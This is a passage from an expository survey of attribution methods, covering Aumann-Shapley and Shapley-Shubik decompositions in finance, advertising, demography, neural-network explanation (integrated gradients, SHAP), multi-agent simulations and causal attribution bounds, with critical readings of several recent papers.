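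The Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik methods can give noticeably different results for financial products, whose values are rarely multilinear. *Aumann-Shapley Values* (Boehme, 2013), an article for actuaries, compares them for a bond that pays 1 million dollars at maturity. Over a year, the bond's yield rises from 5% to 8% and its value falls from 637,628 to 527,292 dollars. The Aumann-Shapley method attributes a gain of 37,284 dollars to the passage of time, and the Shapley-Shubik method attributes 36,616. If the actuary splits the yield into an interest rate and a credit spread, the Shapley-Shubik figure changes to 36,853, while the Aumann-Shapley figure stays the same. The Aumann-Shapley integral is also easy to compute, since evaluating the derivatives at only three points gives 37,283.

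The gap is larger for an option that pays 1 dollar if a share is worth more than 100 dollars on a certain date. Over the final year, the share price rises from 90 to 110 dollars and the option's value rises from 0.314 to 1. The Aumann-Shapley method attributes 0.251 of the increase to the passage of time, while the Shapley-Shubik method attributes only 0.033. The option would lose its entire value of 0.314 if the year passed while the price was still 90, and would gain 0.38 if the year passed after the price had reached 110. The Shapley-Shubik method averages these two effects, which nearly cancel.

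Along the straight line, the price passes 100 halfway through the year, and the passing of the remaining time then removes the risk that it will fall back below 100. Boehme concludes that a method that uses only the corners misses much of the effect of time. Using the straight line, however, means assuming that the price rose steadily. If the price instead stayed at 90 until the last moment and then jumped, the effect of time was entirely harmful.

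A bank or insurer may also change its valuation model during the year. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022) treats the function itself as an additional player. If all the inputs are grouped as a second player, the change of function accounts for the average of its effects at the old and new inputs. If both functions are linear, each term is a coefficient times an input, so the formula for *xy* applies.

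### Average prices and separate prices

The list of variables can affect the result more than the choice of method. Sun and Sundararajan illustrate this with an advertiser who pays for each click on its advertisements. Some of these advertisements appear beside search results, and others, called content advertisements, appear on ordinary websites.

| | Search price | Search clicks | Content price | Content clicks | Average price | Total spending |
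|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1 | 100 | $0.01 | 100 | $0.505 | $101 |
| After | $2 | 100 | $0.02 | 10,000 | $0.0396 | $400 |

Both prices doubled, but the average price fell by 92% because nearly all clicks now come from the cheap content advertisements. Spending rose by 299 dollars.

For search advertisements, only the price changed, so the method attributes the full increase of 100 to price. For content advertisements, spending rose by 199, of which the method attributes 0.01 × 5,050 = 50.50 to price and 9,900 × 0.015 = 148.50 to clicks. Across both types, prices account for +150.50 and clicks for +148.50.

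If the advertiser uses the average price and total clicks instead, the price receives −0.4654 × 5,150 ≈ −2,397 and clicks receive 9,900 × 0.2723 ≈ +2,696. Both calculations apply the formula for *xy* correctly and add up to 299. The second one depends on what 10,100 clicks would have cost at the old average price of 50.5 cents, about 5,100 dollars. That price was an average over equal numbers of search and content clicks, but the extra clicks were all cheap ones. The shift towards cheap clicks therefore appears as a fall in price.

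A natural remedy is to treat the mix of clicks as a separate factor, as demographers do with age structure. Total clicks replace population, each type's share of clicks replaces an age group's proportion, and prices replace rates. Das Gupta's formula then gives a third answer.

| Variables | Prices | Clicks | Mix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and clicks for each type | +150.50 | +148.50 | | 299 |
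| Average price and total clicks | −2,397 | +2,696 | | 299 |
| Prices, total clicks and shares of clicks | +951 | +3,496 | −4,148 | 299 |

The amount attributed to prices now has the right sign, but it is more than three times the increase in spending. One of the combinations in the average has 10,100 clicks at the new prices, with half of the clicks still on search advertisements. That would mean 5,050 search clicks at 2 dollars each, although the advertiser never had more than 100. The combinations are more realistic for a population whose age structure changes slowly, but a demographer could also avoid the problem by using the number of people in each age group.

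Sun and Sundararajan recommend calculating the attributions for each type first and then adding them up. Jin and colleagues did this with countries, adding up their contributions to get the result for Africa. The data cannot always be divided so finely, because a website where the advertiser has only just started to advertise has no old price. It is sensible to stop dividing at the level where somebody sets the price or makes the decision. For example, an advertiser can decide what to bid for a search click but cannot bid for an average click.

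### Results for two periods and for one

An analyst also has to decide how many dates to use. Suppose profit equals *xy* and both variables start the year at 0. By the middle of the year *x* has risen to 1, and by the end *y* has too. Comparing the beginning of the year with the end attributes ½ of the increase in profit to each variable.

A firm that reports twice a year gets a different result. In the first half *x* rises but the profit stays at zero, so neither variable receives anything. In the second half only *y* changes, so it receives the full 1, which is also the total for the year. If *y* had risen first, *x* would have received the full 1, even though the figures for the whole year would have been the same.

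The path used in the two half-year reports turns a corner at the mid-year values, while the path used in the annual report is a straight line, so the two can attribute the year's change differently. Every path method has this problem unless its path for the year passes through the mid-year values and matches its paths for the two halves. Das Gupta's manual has a chapter on comparing three or more populations or dates together instead of two at a time.

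The choice of reporting schedule can change a manager's bonus. If one manager is responsible for *x* and another for *y*, they may prefer different schedules, so the firm should fix the schedule before the results are known.

### Following the observed path

If data exist for many dates, the analyst can use the path the variables actually took. The results for shorter periods then add up to the result for the whole period. Jetses and Christiansen (2021), in *A General Surplus Decomposition Principle in Life Insurance*, update the variables in a fixed order over many short intervals and let the number of intervals grow without limit, to reduce the influence of the order. Christiansen (2021), in *On the decomposition of an insurer's profits and losses*, extends this approach from a single date to the full course of time.

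Shorter intervals help because they reduce the sum of the joint effects. If *x* and *y* both rise steadily from 0 to 1 in *n* equal steps, the joint effect at each step is 1/*n*², so the joint effects add up to 1/*n*. With 100 steps, the order affects only 0.01 of the total.

Market prices do not move so smoothly. In the usual random-walk model, the typical step shrinks only with the square root of the interval, so dividing the interval by 100 makes the typical step a tenth as large. If two prices always move together by 0.1, their joint effect is +0.01 at each step, whether they rise or fall, and 100 steps add up to 1. With 10,000 steps of 0.01, the total is still 1.

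Junike, Stier and Christiansen (2022), in *Sequential decompositions at their limit*, proved that the results for a given order converge as the intervals shrink, provided the profit is a smooth function of the variables. But different orders can have different limits, so averaging the results remains useful. For the corporate bond, even with daily data, the part attributed to the interest rate in 2003 varied by 0.9 percentage points across the orders.

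The length of the intervals also affected Flaig and Junike's averaged results. For 2022, the exchange rate's part varied by 1.0 percentage point depending on whether they used annual, quarterly, monthly, weekly or daily intervals. Results from monthly and daily intervals differed by at most 0.2 points in each of the 20 years, so Flaig and Junike consider monthly data sufficient for such a bond.

In the German comparison, East German men gain 1.70 years more than West German men if Sauerberg changes the weights every year, and 1.86 years more if the average weights of 1990 are applied to the whole change in death rates up to 2019. In the annual figures, this advantage reached 1.91 years in 2001 and then shrank because death rates fell slightly faster in the West from then on.

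Attributing changes along the observed path can assign a nonzero contribution to a variable that ends where it began. Suppose that in the product *xy*, both variables start at 0. First *x* rises to 1, then *y* rises to 1, then *x* falls back to 0, and finally *y* falls back to 0. The rise in *y* adds 1 because *x* is 1 at the time, and the fall in *x* removes 1 because *y* is 1 at the time. In total *y* receives +1 and *x* receives −1, although both variables and the product are back at zero. This may be a fair record for a trader whose daily gains and losses are real payments, but a manager who only wants to compare two year-end figures would find it hard to explain.

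To follow the path, the analyst needs the values of all the variables on the same dates. Daily market prices meet this condition, as do annual death rates in countries with good records, but censuses and annual accounts often do not. Even with frequent data, the analyst must assume a path between observations. If the variables move smoothly, this assumption matters less as the gaps get shorter.

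## Explaining the outputs of neural networks, 2017–2026

A firm explaining a rise in spending can compare two real figures, the old and the new. A neural network that labels a photograph produces one output for one input, so there is no earlier output to compare it with. To apply the Aumann-Shapley method, the analyst has to supply a starting input, called the baseline, and explain why the network's output for the photograph differs from its output for the baseline.

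In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan applied the formula in this way and called the result integrated gradients. Mukund Sundararajan had also co-written the 2011 paper on multilinear functions. The function *f* is the network's score for one possible answer, such as "fireboat". The variables, called features, are the numbers that make up the input, such as the brightness of each pixel. The usual baseline for photographs is a black image.

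Nobody can write down the integral for a network with millions of parameters, so a computer replaces it with a sum over *m* points on the straight line:

$$z_i\approx(s_i-r_i)\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\partial_i f\Bigl(r+\tfrac{k}{m}(s-r)\Bigr).$$

The partial derivatives together form the gradient, and standard software computes all of them in one pass through the network.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose a network has a single neuron, two features and the output max(0, 2*x* + *y* − 1), which stays at zero until 2*x* + *y* exceeds 1. The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 2 at the input (1, 1). The derivatives at the input are 2 and 1, which add up to 3, more than the rise in output. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, where *x* = *y* = *t*, the derivatives are zero until *t* = ⅓ and then 2 and 1. Averaging them along the line gives attributions of 1.33 to *x*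 and 0.67 to *y*, which add up to 2.

With 20 points, 14 lie beyond the threshold, and the sum gives 1.4 and 0.7, which total 2.1, or 5% too much. With 100 points, the total is 2.01. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points to come within 5%, and up to 1,000 for a translation network. The analyst can use completeness as a check, and should use more points if the attributions do not add up to the actual change in output.

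The gradient at the input can also understate a feature's effect. If the output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at 2 is zero, although the feature produced the whole output. Some earlier methods avoided this problem but gave different answers for two networks that compute the same function. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) illustrates this with Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley value layer by layer. If a network multiplies three features by first multiplying two of them, Deep SHAP gives the third feature ½ and the others ¼ each. Integrated gradients depends only on the function, so it gives each feature ⅓.

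The attributions helped Sundararajan and colleagues find faults in neural networks. A network that classified questions had learned to treat the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions, which led the researchers to discover that the network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

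### The choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero that conveys no signal. This recommendation does not always determine a single baseline. The neuron's output is zero at both (0, 0) and (0, 1), and using (0, 1) instead of (0, 0) as the baseline raises the attribution to *x* from 1.33 to 2 and lowers the attribution to *y* to zero.

Using a black image as the baseline causes a problem for photographs of dark objects. As *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* explains, a black pixel is the same in the baseline and the photograph, so it receives zero attribution, even if the network recognises a blackbird by its black feathers. Possible remedies are to average the results from a black and a white baseline, or from many baselines drawn from the training data.

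A defender can reply that choosing a baseline is part of specifying the question. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age receives no attribution, and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. An auditor who suspects age discrimination would need a baseline with a different age. This reply works well when somebody has such a question in mind, but a photograph often has no obvious comparison. Averaging over baselines then requires choosing a collection of images instead of a single image.

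### Dim photographs and other paths

Between the baseline and the input, the network has to process inputs unlike any in its training data. On the straight line from a black image to a photograph, these inputs are darker versions of the photograph. If features switch one at a time instead, the inputs are mixtures of black pixels and pixels from the photograph, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider less realistic than the darker versions. For text, the usual baseline is a list of zeros that does not correspond to any words.

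This matters more for a network than for the firm's spending. Multiplying amount, price and exchange rate gives the correct spending even for purchases that never took place, but training does little to control a network's output on inputs unlike its training data. Two networks could agree on every real photograph but differ on the dimmed versions, and so give different attributions. The gradient also fluctuates sharply along the line, which makes the attributions noisy.

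Several researchers responded by changing the path. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* lists one method that starts from a blurred photograph and gradually sharpens it, and another that guides the path to accumulate less noise. Blurred photographs look more like real ones than dim ones do, but a pixel may brighten and darken again as the image sharpens, so it can receive credit even if it ends where it began. A path guided by the network's gradients depends on the function, as the path in the Moulin-Shenker rule does, so the method is no longer additive. An engineer who only wants to see which part of an image the network responds to may accept these drawbacks, but they are harder to accept if the numbers have to account for the score.

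### The discrete counterpart and its many versions

The Shapley-Shubik method can also use a baseline, a version Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley. For the neuron with baseline (0, 0), *x* alone produces an output of 1 and *y* alone produces an output of 0. Baseline Shapley therefore assigns 1.5 to *x* and 0.5 to *y*, while integrated gradients assigns them 1.33 and 0.67.

Their own example is (*x* + *y*)³, with *x* rising from 0 to 5 and *y* from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients divides the change of 216 into 180 and 36, in proportion to the increases in *x* and *y*, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. They find the proportional split slightly more principled. When the function is the smaller of two features, with values 1 and 3, integrated gradients attributes everything to the feature with value 1, which limits the output, while Baseline Shapley attributes ½ to each. Sundararajan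 and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

Users of the Shapley value often justify it by its uniqueness. But Shapley's theorem starts from a number for every coalition, and a model normally needs a value for every feature to produce an output. Someone therefore has to define what it means for a feature to be absent, and the Shapley value is unique only for a given definition. Baseline Shapley gives an absent feature its baseline value. SHAP, a widely used method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is based on the average output over the cases in which the present features have their observed values.

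Sundararajan and Najmi use a model that outputs *y*² and ignores *x* to show how much the answers can differ. In nearly all the data, *x* is 1 and *y* is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. In one rare case, both features equal 5 and the output is 25. Knowing either feature is enough to identify the rare case, so whichever comes first accounts for the whole difference of 22.5. Each feature therefore receives 11.25, whereas Baseline Shapley attributes nothing to *x*.

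The same thing happened with real data when Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but the conditional version of the Shapley value gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. When they added a tiny amount of noise, so that no two patients shared exactly the same value, all ten features received identical attributions. Averaging over patients with similar values reduced the problem, but the results then depended on how similar the values had to be.

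An attribution of 11.25 to *x* makes sense if the question is what an observer could learn about the output from *x*. It would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses a forbidden feature. The theorem can't be used to choose between these questions, because its axioms apply only after the choice is made.

### Corrections to the uniqueness claims

The 2017 paper also claimed, in two steps, that integrated gradients is unique. It first stated that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity (additivity extended to weighted sums), the dummy axiom and the requirement that attributions depend only on the function the network computes. It then stated that the straight line is the only path that always treats symmetric features alike. Both statements turned out to be false as written.

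The first relied on Friedman's path theorem, whose assumptions about costs and cost shares do not hold for networks. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* shows that without these assumptions, the axioms also permit paths on which a feature moves back and forth. For the product *xy*, one such path starts at (0, 0) and moves one feature at a time between 0 and 1. It raises *x*, raises *y*, lowers *x*, lowers *y*, then raises *x* and *y* again in that order. This path attributes −1 to *x* and 2 to *y*. It satisfies all the listed axioms, but no average of paths on which the features only rise could give *x* a negative value.

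An extra axiom called non-decreasing positivity repairs the argument. It requires that no attribution be negative if the function never falls as the features move towards their final values, and it resembles the conditional nonnegativity axiom of the 2011 theorem. With the extra axiom, every permitted method is an average over paths on which each feature moves only towards its final value. The result holds for analytic functions, a class of very smooth functions, and extends to networks with kinks as long as the paths do not run along the kinks. The same gap in the argument invalidates the uniqueness claims in *The Many Shapley Values*.

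Lerma and Lucas found the fault in the second statement in 2021. The symmetry condition applies only when two features have the same baseline value and the same final value, so a rule for two features could use the straight line in those cases and any other path in the rest. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) fixes this by adding affine scale invariance. As in the 2011 theorem, rescaling turns every change in two features into a change from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where symmetry applies.

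The Shapley-Shubik method also passes both tests. The argument excludes it only by requiring a single path instead of an average over paths, and the main reason for that requirement is speed. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so switching them one at a time in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, and an average needs many orders. Speed is a good practical reason to use integrated gradients, but it doesn't show which attributions are right.

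Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also give three characterisations that do not assume a single path. The first uses proportionality, the average cost axiom from cost sharing. This is a stronger requirement for networks because neurons add up their inputs. If we measure *x* in the one-neuron network in half-units, the output depends only on the sum of the features, whose values are now 2 and 1. Proportionality and affine scale invariance then require the split of 1.33 and 0.67. The second characterisation uses a monotonicity condition like Young's, and the third specifies how to divide products of powers and requires continuity when polynomials approximate the function.

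A uniquely determined attribution can still be unstable. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* shows that for a common class of networks, a tiny change in the input can sharply change the attributions, just as a small change in demand sharply changed the cost shares when the cost was max(*x*, *y*).

### What the attributions cannot reveal about a model

People often read a positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; final version 2024) examines such inferences for all methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

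The difficulty arises even with one feature. The functions *x* and 3*x* − 2*x*² both equal 0 at *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 1, so any complete method attributes 1 to *x* for both. But at *x* = 1 a small further increase in *x* raises the first function and lowers the second. A rejected applicant who saw only the attribution could not tell whether a higher *x* would help. With one feature there are no joint effects, so a different path would give the same attribution.

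The theorem states that for "mildly rich" classes of models, a user of these methods cannot be shown to do better than random guessing at how the model would behave if a feature changed. The same is true of two common uses of attributions, advising people how to obtain a better decision and finding features that a model should not be relying on. The theorem does not hold under strong assumptions about the data or how the model was trained. Even for some very simple models it does not cover, the methods lead to wrong inferences with significant probability.

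The result is consistent with the axioms, which concern how to divide a known change between two points among the variables. To find out what happens at a third point, one can run the model there. The theorem does undermine the habit of relying on a list of attributions instead.

Later work looked for ways around such limits. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single features can fail even for extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers two features that carry nearly the same information. Retraining a model may then produce an equally accurate one that relies on the other feature. A ranking that puts either feature first is wrong for one of the models, so no ranking can be faithful to every model, stable across them and complete in the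 sense of ordering every pair. The proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it. The paper proposes averaging over an ensemble of models, which gives stable results but describes no single model exactly.

### Splitting joint effects into steps

In *Aumann-SHAP* (March 2026), Belahcen and Mussard returned to the older question of how to divide joint effects. They studied counterfactual explanations, such as which changes to a rejected loan application would have led to acceptance. The start point is the actual application and the end point is the successful one, so both have a clear meaning.

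Their method first separates the change into the effects of single features and the joint effects of each group. It then follows each joint effect as its features move. For two features that have covered fractions *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> of their changes, and a model output *g*, the joint effect so far is

$$r(t_1,t_2)=g(t_1,t_2)-g(t_1,0)-g(0,t_2)+g(0,0).$$

The method cuts each feature's change into *m* steps and uses the Shapley value, with the steps as players, to divide the joint effect among the features. One step per feature gives the equal split, and for smooth models the result approaches the Aumann-Shapley split as the steps get finer. In that limit, by additivity, each feature's total is the same as under integrated gradients. Unlike integrated gradients, the method also breaks that total down by joint effect and works for models without useful gradients, such as XGBoost,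 which combines many decision trees. A coalition's value depends only on how many steps of each feature it includes, so three features with ten steps each require evaluating the model at 1,331 grid points instead of for more than a billion coalitions.

Belahcen and Mussard motivate the method with the function *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + 1 and object that the Shapley value splits its product term equally. But this function is multilinear, so their method also gives ½ of that term to each feature, however fine the steps. The two rules differ on their test function *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>² + *x*<sub>3</sub>, where their method's split of the joint effect approaches ⅓ and ⅔. They call this split the ground truth and the Shapley value's equal split biased. Since they define the ground truth by the Aumann-Shapley formula, the test can show only that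 the program converges to the formula, not that the formula is right. If the second feature were recorded as its square, both rules would give ½ to each feature.

Their experiments with real data used three well-known datasets. One of them, German Credit, describes 1,000 loan applicants. One applicant's score had to rise from 0.144 to at least 0.8, and the two rules divided the gain of 0.657 as follows.

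| Feature | Equal split | Five steps per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Checking account | 0.333 | 0.439 |
| Credit history | 0.177 | 0.093 |
| Loans elsewhere | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Housing | 0.017 | 0.012 |

The checking account ranks first under both rules, but credit history and loans elsewhere swap ranks. The two rules ordered the features differently for 17 of 138 low-scoring applicants (12.3%). This percentage measures how often the rules disagree and can't establish which one describes the model better, although Belahcen and Mussard treat it as a measure of faithfulness.

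In the heart disease data, which cover 303 patients, Belahcen and Mussard compared one healthy patient with one who had the disease. The two differed in cholesterol, maximum heart rate and an electrocardiogram reading, and the joint effect of the three on the model's score was 0.0103. An equal split gives each about +0.0034. The step method gives cholesterol −0.0044 and the other two +0.0069 and +0.0077. This is weak evidence for Belahcen and Mussard's claim that the step method corrects a sign error with serious medical consequences. It concerns one small joint effect for one pair of patients, not cholesterol's total attribution, and nothing in the data establishes the correct sign. The model was XGBoost, whose output jumps at thresholds, so the theorem about the limit does not apply.

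The third experiment comes closer to an independent test. It used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a network that recognised 99.7% of them. Starting from an image of a 1, Belahcen and Mussard replaced pixels with those of a 7, highest attributions first. The network's probability for 7 reached 50% after they had replaced 4 of the 109 differing pixels with the step method, 5 with the equal split, and 14 when they instead started with the pixels that differed most. The advertised 3.5-fold saving compares the 4 pixels with the 14. Both versions of the Shapley value needed 6 pixels to reach 90%. A difference of one pixel for one pair of images, with attributions estimated from random orders, gives little reason to prefer the finer steps.

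In the credit example, an applicant either has a checking account or does not, so a step a fifth of the way from "no" to "yes" doesn't correspond to any applicant. For yes-or-no features like this, Belahcen and Mussard propose mixing the outputs instead of the inputs. A fifth of the way along, the output is four fifths of the score without the account plus one fifth of the score with it. If both features are yes-or-no and their outputs are mixed this way, the result is Owen's multilinear extension, and the method splits the joint effect equally for any number of steps.

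Yet they report an unequal split, 0.114 for the checking account and 0.018 for credit history, although they describe the applicant as simply switching both. If both are yes-or-no features, these figures must come from running the model on intermediate values that no applicant could have. The scores at those values reflect how the classifier fills the gap between its training cases. Finer steps make sense for a loan amount or a duration, but for two yes-or-no features, only the scores at the four possible combinations of values are meaningful, and the equal split uses all four.

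### Credit for collective outcomes

In the largest application so far, the features are people. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (May 2026) studies simulations in which many language-model agents interact, to find which of them drive a collective outcome such as a surge of interest in a topic. Its largest test, however, used public data on 1,671,587 real users of the social network Bluesky over 14 days in April 2026.

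Each user has three numbers, which are the logarithms of one plus their followers, their posts on a topic and the replies they received. One of the study's measures of the topic's "heat" is log(1 + *ABC*), where *A*, *B* and *C* are the averages of the three numbers over all users. With a baseline of zero, the Aumann-Shapley integral has a simple solution:

$$z_i=\frac{f}{3}\left(\frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}+\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}+\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\right).$$

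The three averages play the same role, so each accounts for a third of the heat. Users share each third in proportion to their own numbers. A laptop-class processor evaluated the formula for a million users in about 9 milliseconds. Estimating Shapley values from 1,000 samples took about 15 minutes.

That speed depends on having a formula. For a neural network trained to imitate the heat measure, the study had to sum gradients, which took 16.7 seconds for all the users. With 30 evenly spaced points, the sum of the attributions missed the actual change by 39%, an error that might have gone unnoticed without the completeness check. Using 120 points, spaced more densely near the baseline where the gradient changed fastest, reduced the gap to 0.3%.

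The main finding is that the users with the most followers receive a larger share of the heat in small samples. For one topic, the 10% of users with the most followers received 24% of the heat when the calculation covered everyone. In samples of 100 drawn from the most visible 5% of users, members of the same group received 48%. Most of this increase comes from the sampling, as the study acknowledges. Even under a measure that averages the users' numbers, which leaves no joint effects to divide, the share of the top 1% rises from 2.1% to 22.5%.

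Joint effects make the distortion harder to correct afterwards. Suppose three agents have values 1, 1 and 2, and the outcome is the sum of the products of each pair of values. The agents' shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. If the sample contains only the first and third agents, each receives 50%. Multiplying both shares by the same factor cannot turn them into 30% and 40%, whereas for a plain average a single factor always works.

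The tests with simulated agents were much smaller. The ranking's correlation with the one from sampled Shapley values was 0.80 in an economic simulation with 10 agents and 0.96 in a social simulation with 20. The reported perfect match between the top ten agents in the economic simulation was inevitable, since there were only ten agents. A more informative test in the same simulation replaced the five highest-ranked agents with inactive ones, which lowered the outcome measure by 76%, compared with 77% for sampled Shapley values and 40% for a random choice. A third simulation had 1,000 agents, but language models only supplied a small set of personalities and messages for an otherwise fixed process. Sampled Shapley values were too slow to compute for comparison there.

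The choice of baseline matters here too. Replacing zero with the average user left the ranking almost unchanged. But when the baseline was each user's activity on the first day, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.08, and the two lists of the top 100 users overlapped by only 0.32, where 1 would mean identical lists. The study keeps the zero baseline because a single day's data fluctuate. However, people who ask who drove a surge of interest usually mean the change since it began, and the first day is a more natural baseline for that question.

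The formula is fast because it never reruns the simulation. It varies how much each agent's recorded activity counts toward the outcome measure, ignoring how the other agents would have reacted. If a popular user had stayed silent, other users might have posted less about the topic too, but the formula still credits those posts to the users who wrote them. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* therefore does not claim that its attributions show what would have happened without an agent. It also does not test the case its title suggests, in which a language model measures the outcome of a simulation with a million agents.

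## How far joint effects can be divided at all

Every attribution method has to divide each joint effect among the variables. The objection is that no division can be correct, because the variables produce the joint effect together. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, study a case in which most of the change is a joint effect. Among workers who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, 0.12% developed lung cancer. The rate was 0.95% for smokers, 0.67% for workers exposed to asbestos and 4.51% for workers with both exposures. Smoking alone adds 0.83 percentage points and asbestos alone adds 0.55, so 3.01 points of the total 4.39-point increase are a joint effect. More data would give more precise rates, but would not show how much of the 3.01 points to attribute to smoking.

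Finding joint effects and dividing them are separate tasks. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) separates these tasks for climate models. A model's outputs for all combinations of influences determine every joint effect exactly, and only the division needs a further rule. Jansma ran a simple climate model for all 16,384 combinations of 14 influences in a high-emissions scenario. Together, the 14 influences produced 141.3 degree-years of warming above 2 °C by 2100, where one degree-year is a year spent one degree above that threshold. Their separate effects add up to 108.9, so joint effects account for the remaining 23%. An influence that warms the planet by 1 °C on its own adds no degree-years, but it can add many once other influences have brought the temperature to the threshold.

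Philosophers also dispute whether causation comes in degrees, and Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) examine the arguments that it does. Users of the Aumann-Shapley-Shubik method can avoid that dispute if they claim only to divide a number according to stated rules, though they still have to defend the rules.

### Two causes in sequence

In *Causal Attribution Bounds*, Weitze (2025) turns the objection into a theorem about two causes, where the earlier one can affect whether the later one occurs. Suppose a customer may see a video advertisement and later a search advertisement. The video alone would raise her spending by 10 dollars, the search ad alone by 20, and both together by 50, so their interaction adds 20. She may see the search ad whether or not she sees the video, or only because the video made her look up the product. Weitze splits the combined effect into five parts that cover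 both possibilities.

| Part of the combined effect | Sees the search ad anyway | Sees it only because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the video, *D*<sub>1</sub> | 10 | 10 |
| Direct effect of the search ad, *D*<sub>2</sub> | 20 | 0 |
| Indirect effect, *I* | 0 | 20 |
| Direct interaction, *X*<sub>D</sub> | 20 | 0 |
| Indirect interaction, *X*<sub>I</sub> | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

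Each direct effect goes to its own ad, because the other ad plays no part in it. The remaining three parts need both ads. The indirect effect, for instance, exists because the video led the customer to the search ad and because the search ad then worked, so both have a reasonable claim to it. Weitze therefore calls a rule a causal decomposition if it has the form

$$z_1=D_1+\lambda_1 I+\lambda_2 X_D+\lambda_3 X_I,$$
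$$z_2=D_2+(1-\lambda_1)I+(1-\lambda_2)X_D+(1-\lambda_3)X_I,$$

where each λ is any number from 0 to 1 and is the same for every person.

Four properties lead to the same set of rules:

- Linearity: additivity holds, and multiplying an outcome by a constant multiplies its credits by that constant.
- No Credit for No Effect: a cause that does not occur or cannot affect the outcome receives nothing.
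- No Blame for No Harm: a cause that can only help, and helps at least as much when the other cause is present, never receives negative credit.
- Symmetry of Causal Changes: the same shares apply whether the video leads a customer to the search ad or keeps her away from it.

Weitze proves that a rule has all four properties exactly when it is a causal decomposition. By linearity, the video's credit is a weighted sum of its effect alone, the search ad's effect alone and the interaction. If only the first of these is nonzero, the search ad receives nothing, so the video receives everything. If only the second is nonzero, the video can receive credit only by changing whether the customer sees the search ad. If only the interaction is nonzero, neither ad has an effect without the other, and the properties do not fix their shares. No Blame for No Harm then keeps every share between 0 and 1.

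The first three properties resemble the additivity, dummy and conditional nonnegativity axioms of the 2011 theorem. Nothing on Weitze's list resembles anonymity, the axiom that set the free weight to one half, so an equal split is one of infinitely many admissible rules. The properties do exclude some common practices. For example, many advertisers give all the credit to the last ad a customer saw, even if that ad had no effect.

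### Attribution bounds in two experiments

Weitze recommends reporting attribution bounds instead of choosing the shares. These bounds are the smallest and largest average credit that any causal decomposition gives to a cause. For customers who see the search ad anyway, the video's credit ranges from 10 to 30 dollars and the search ad's from 20 to 40. For customers who see the search ad only because of the video, the video's credit ranges from 10 to 50 dollars and the search ad's from 0 to 40. Unlike a margin of error, the gap between the bounds does not shrink as the sample grows, and it disappears only if there are no joint effects to divide.

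Weitze calculated the bounds for two published experiments. In one, by Ted Brader, Nicholas Valentino and Elizabeth Suhay, participants read a news story about immigration that focused on either Latino or European immigrants. Weitze treats the Latino version as the earlier cause and the reader's anxiety as the later one. The outcome is negative feeling towards immigrants, measured in standard deviations. The data cover 265 people with complete records.

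In the other experiment, growth-stunted toddlers in Jamaica received psychosocial stimulation, a nutritional supplement, both or neither. Researchers interviewed 105 of the 129 participants again as adults, and the outcome is the logarithm of their earnings.

| Experiment | Cause | Lower bound | Upper bound | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News story | Latino version | 0.037 | 0.156 | 0.451 |
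| News story | Anxiety | 0.295 | 0.413 | 0.451 |
| Jamaica | Stimulation | 0.172 | 0.178 | 0.119 |
| Jamaica | Supplement | −0.060 | −0.053 | 0.119 |

Rules that have all four properties can give the news story as little credit as 0.037, which is not statistically significant, or as much as 0.156, which is. Someone could therefore choose a rule to play down or stress the story's influence. But anxiety receives more credit than the story under every admissible rule, so the data do support a ranking of the two causes.

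That ranking depends on an assumption the bounds do not cover. The experimenters assigned the stories at random but could not assign anxiety. Weitze therefore has to assume that, among people with the same story and the same recorded characteristics, anxiety is unrelated to how they would otherwise feel about immigrants. If people who already dislike immigration become anxious more easily, the figures overstate anxiety's contribution.

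The Jamaican bounds are narrow partly because the researchers assigned stimulation and supplements independently. Neither could cause the other, so two of the three joint effects are zero apart from sampling error. The estimated interaction was also close to zero, at −0.003. The choice of rule therefore hardly matters, but the contributions remain uncertain because the combined effect is not statistically significant and a larger interaction could easily have gone undetected with 105 people.

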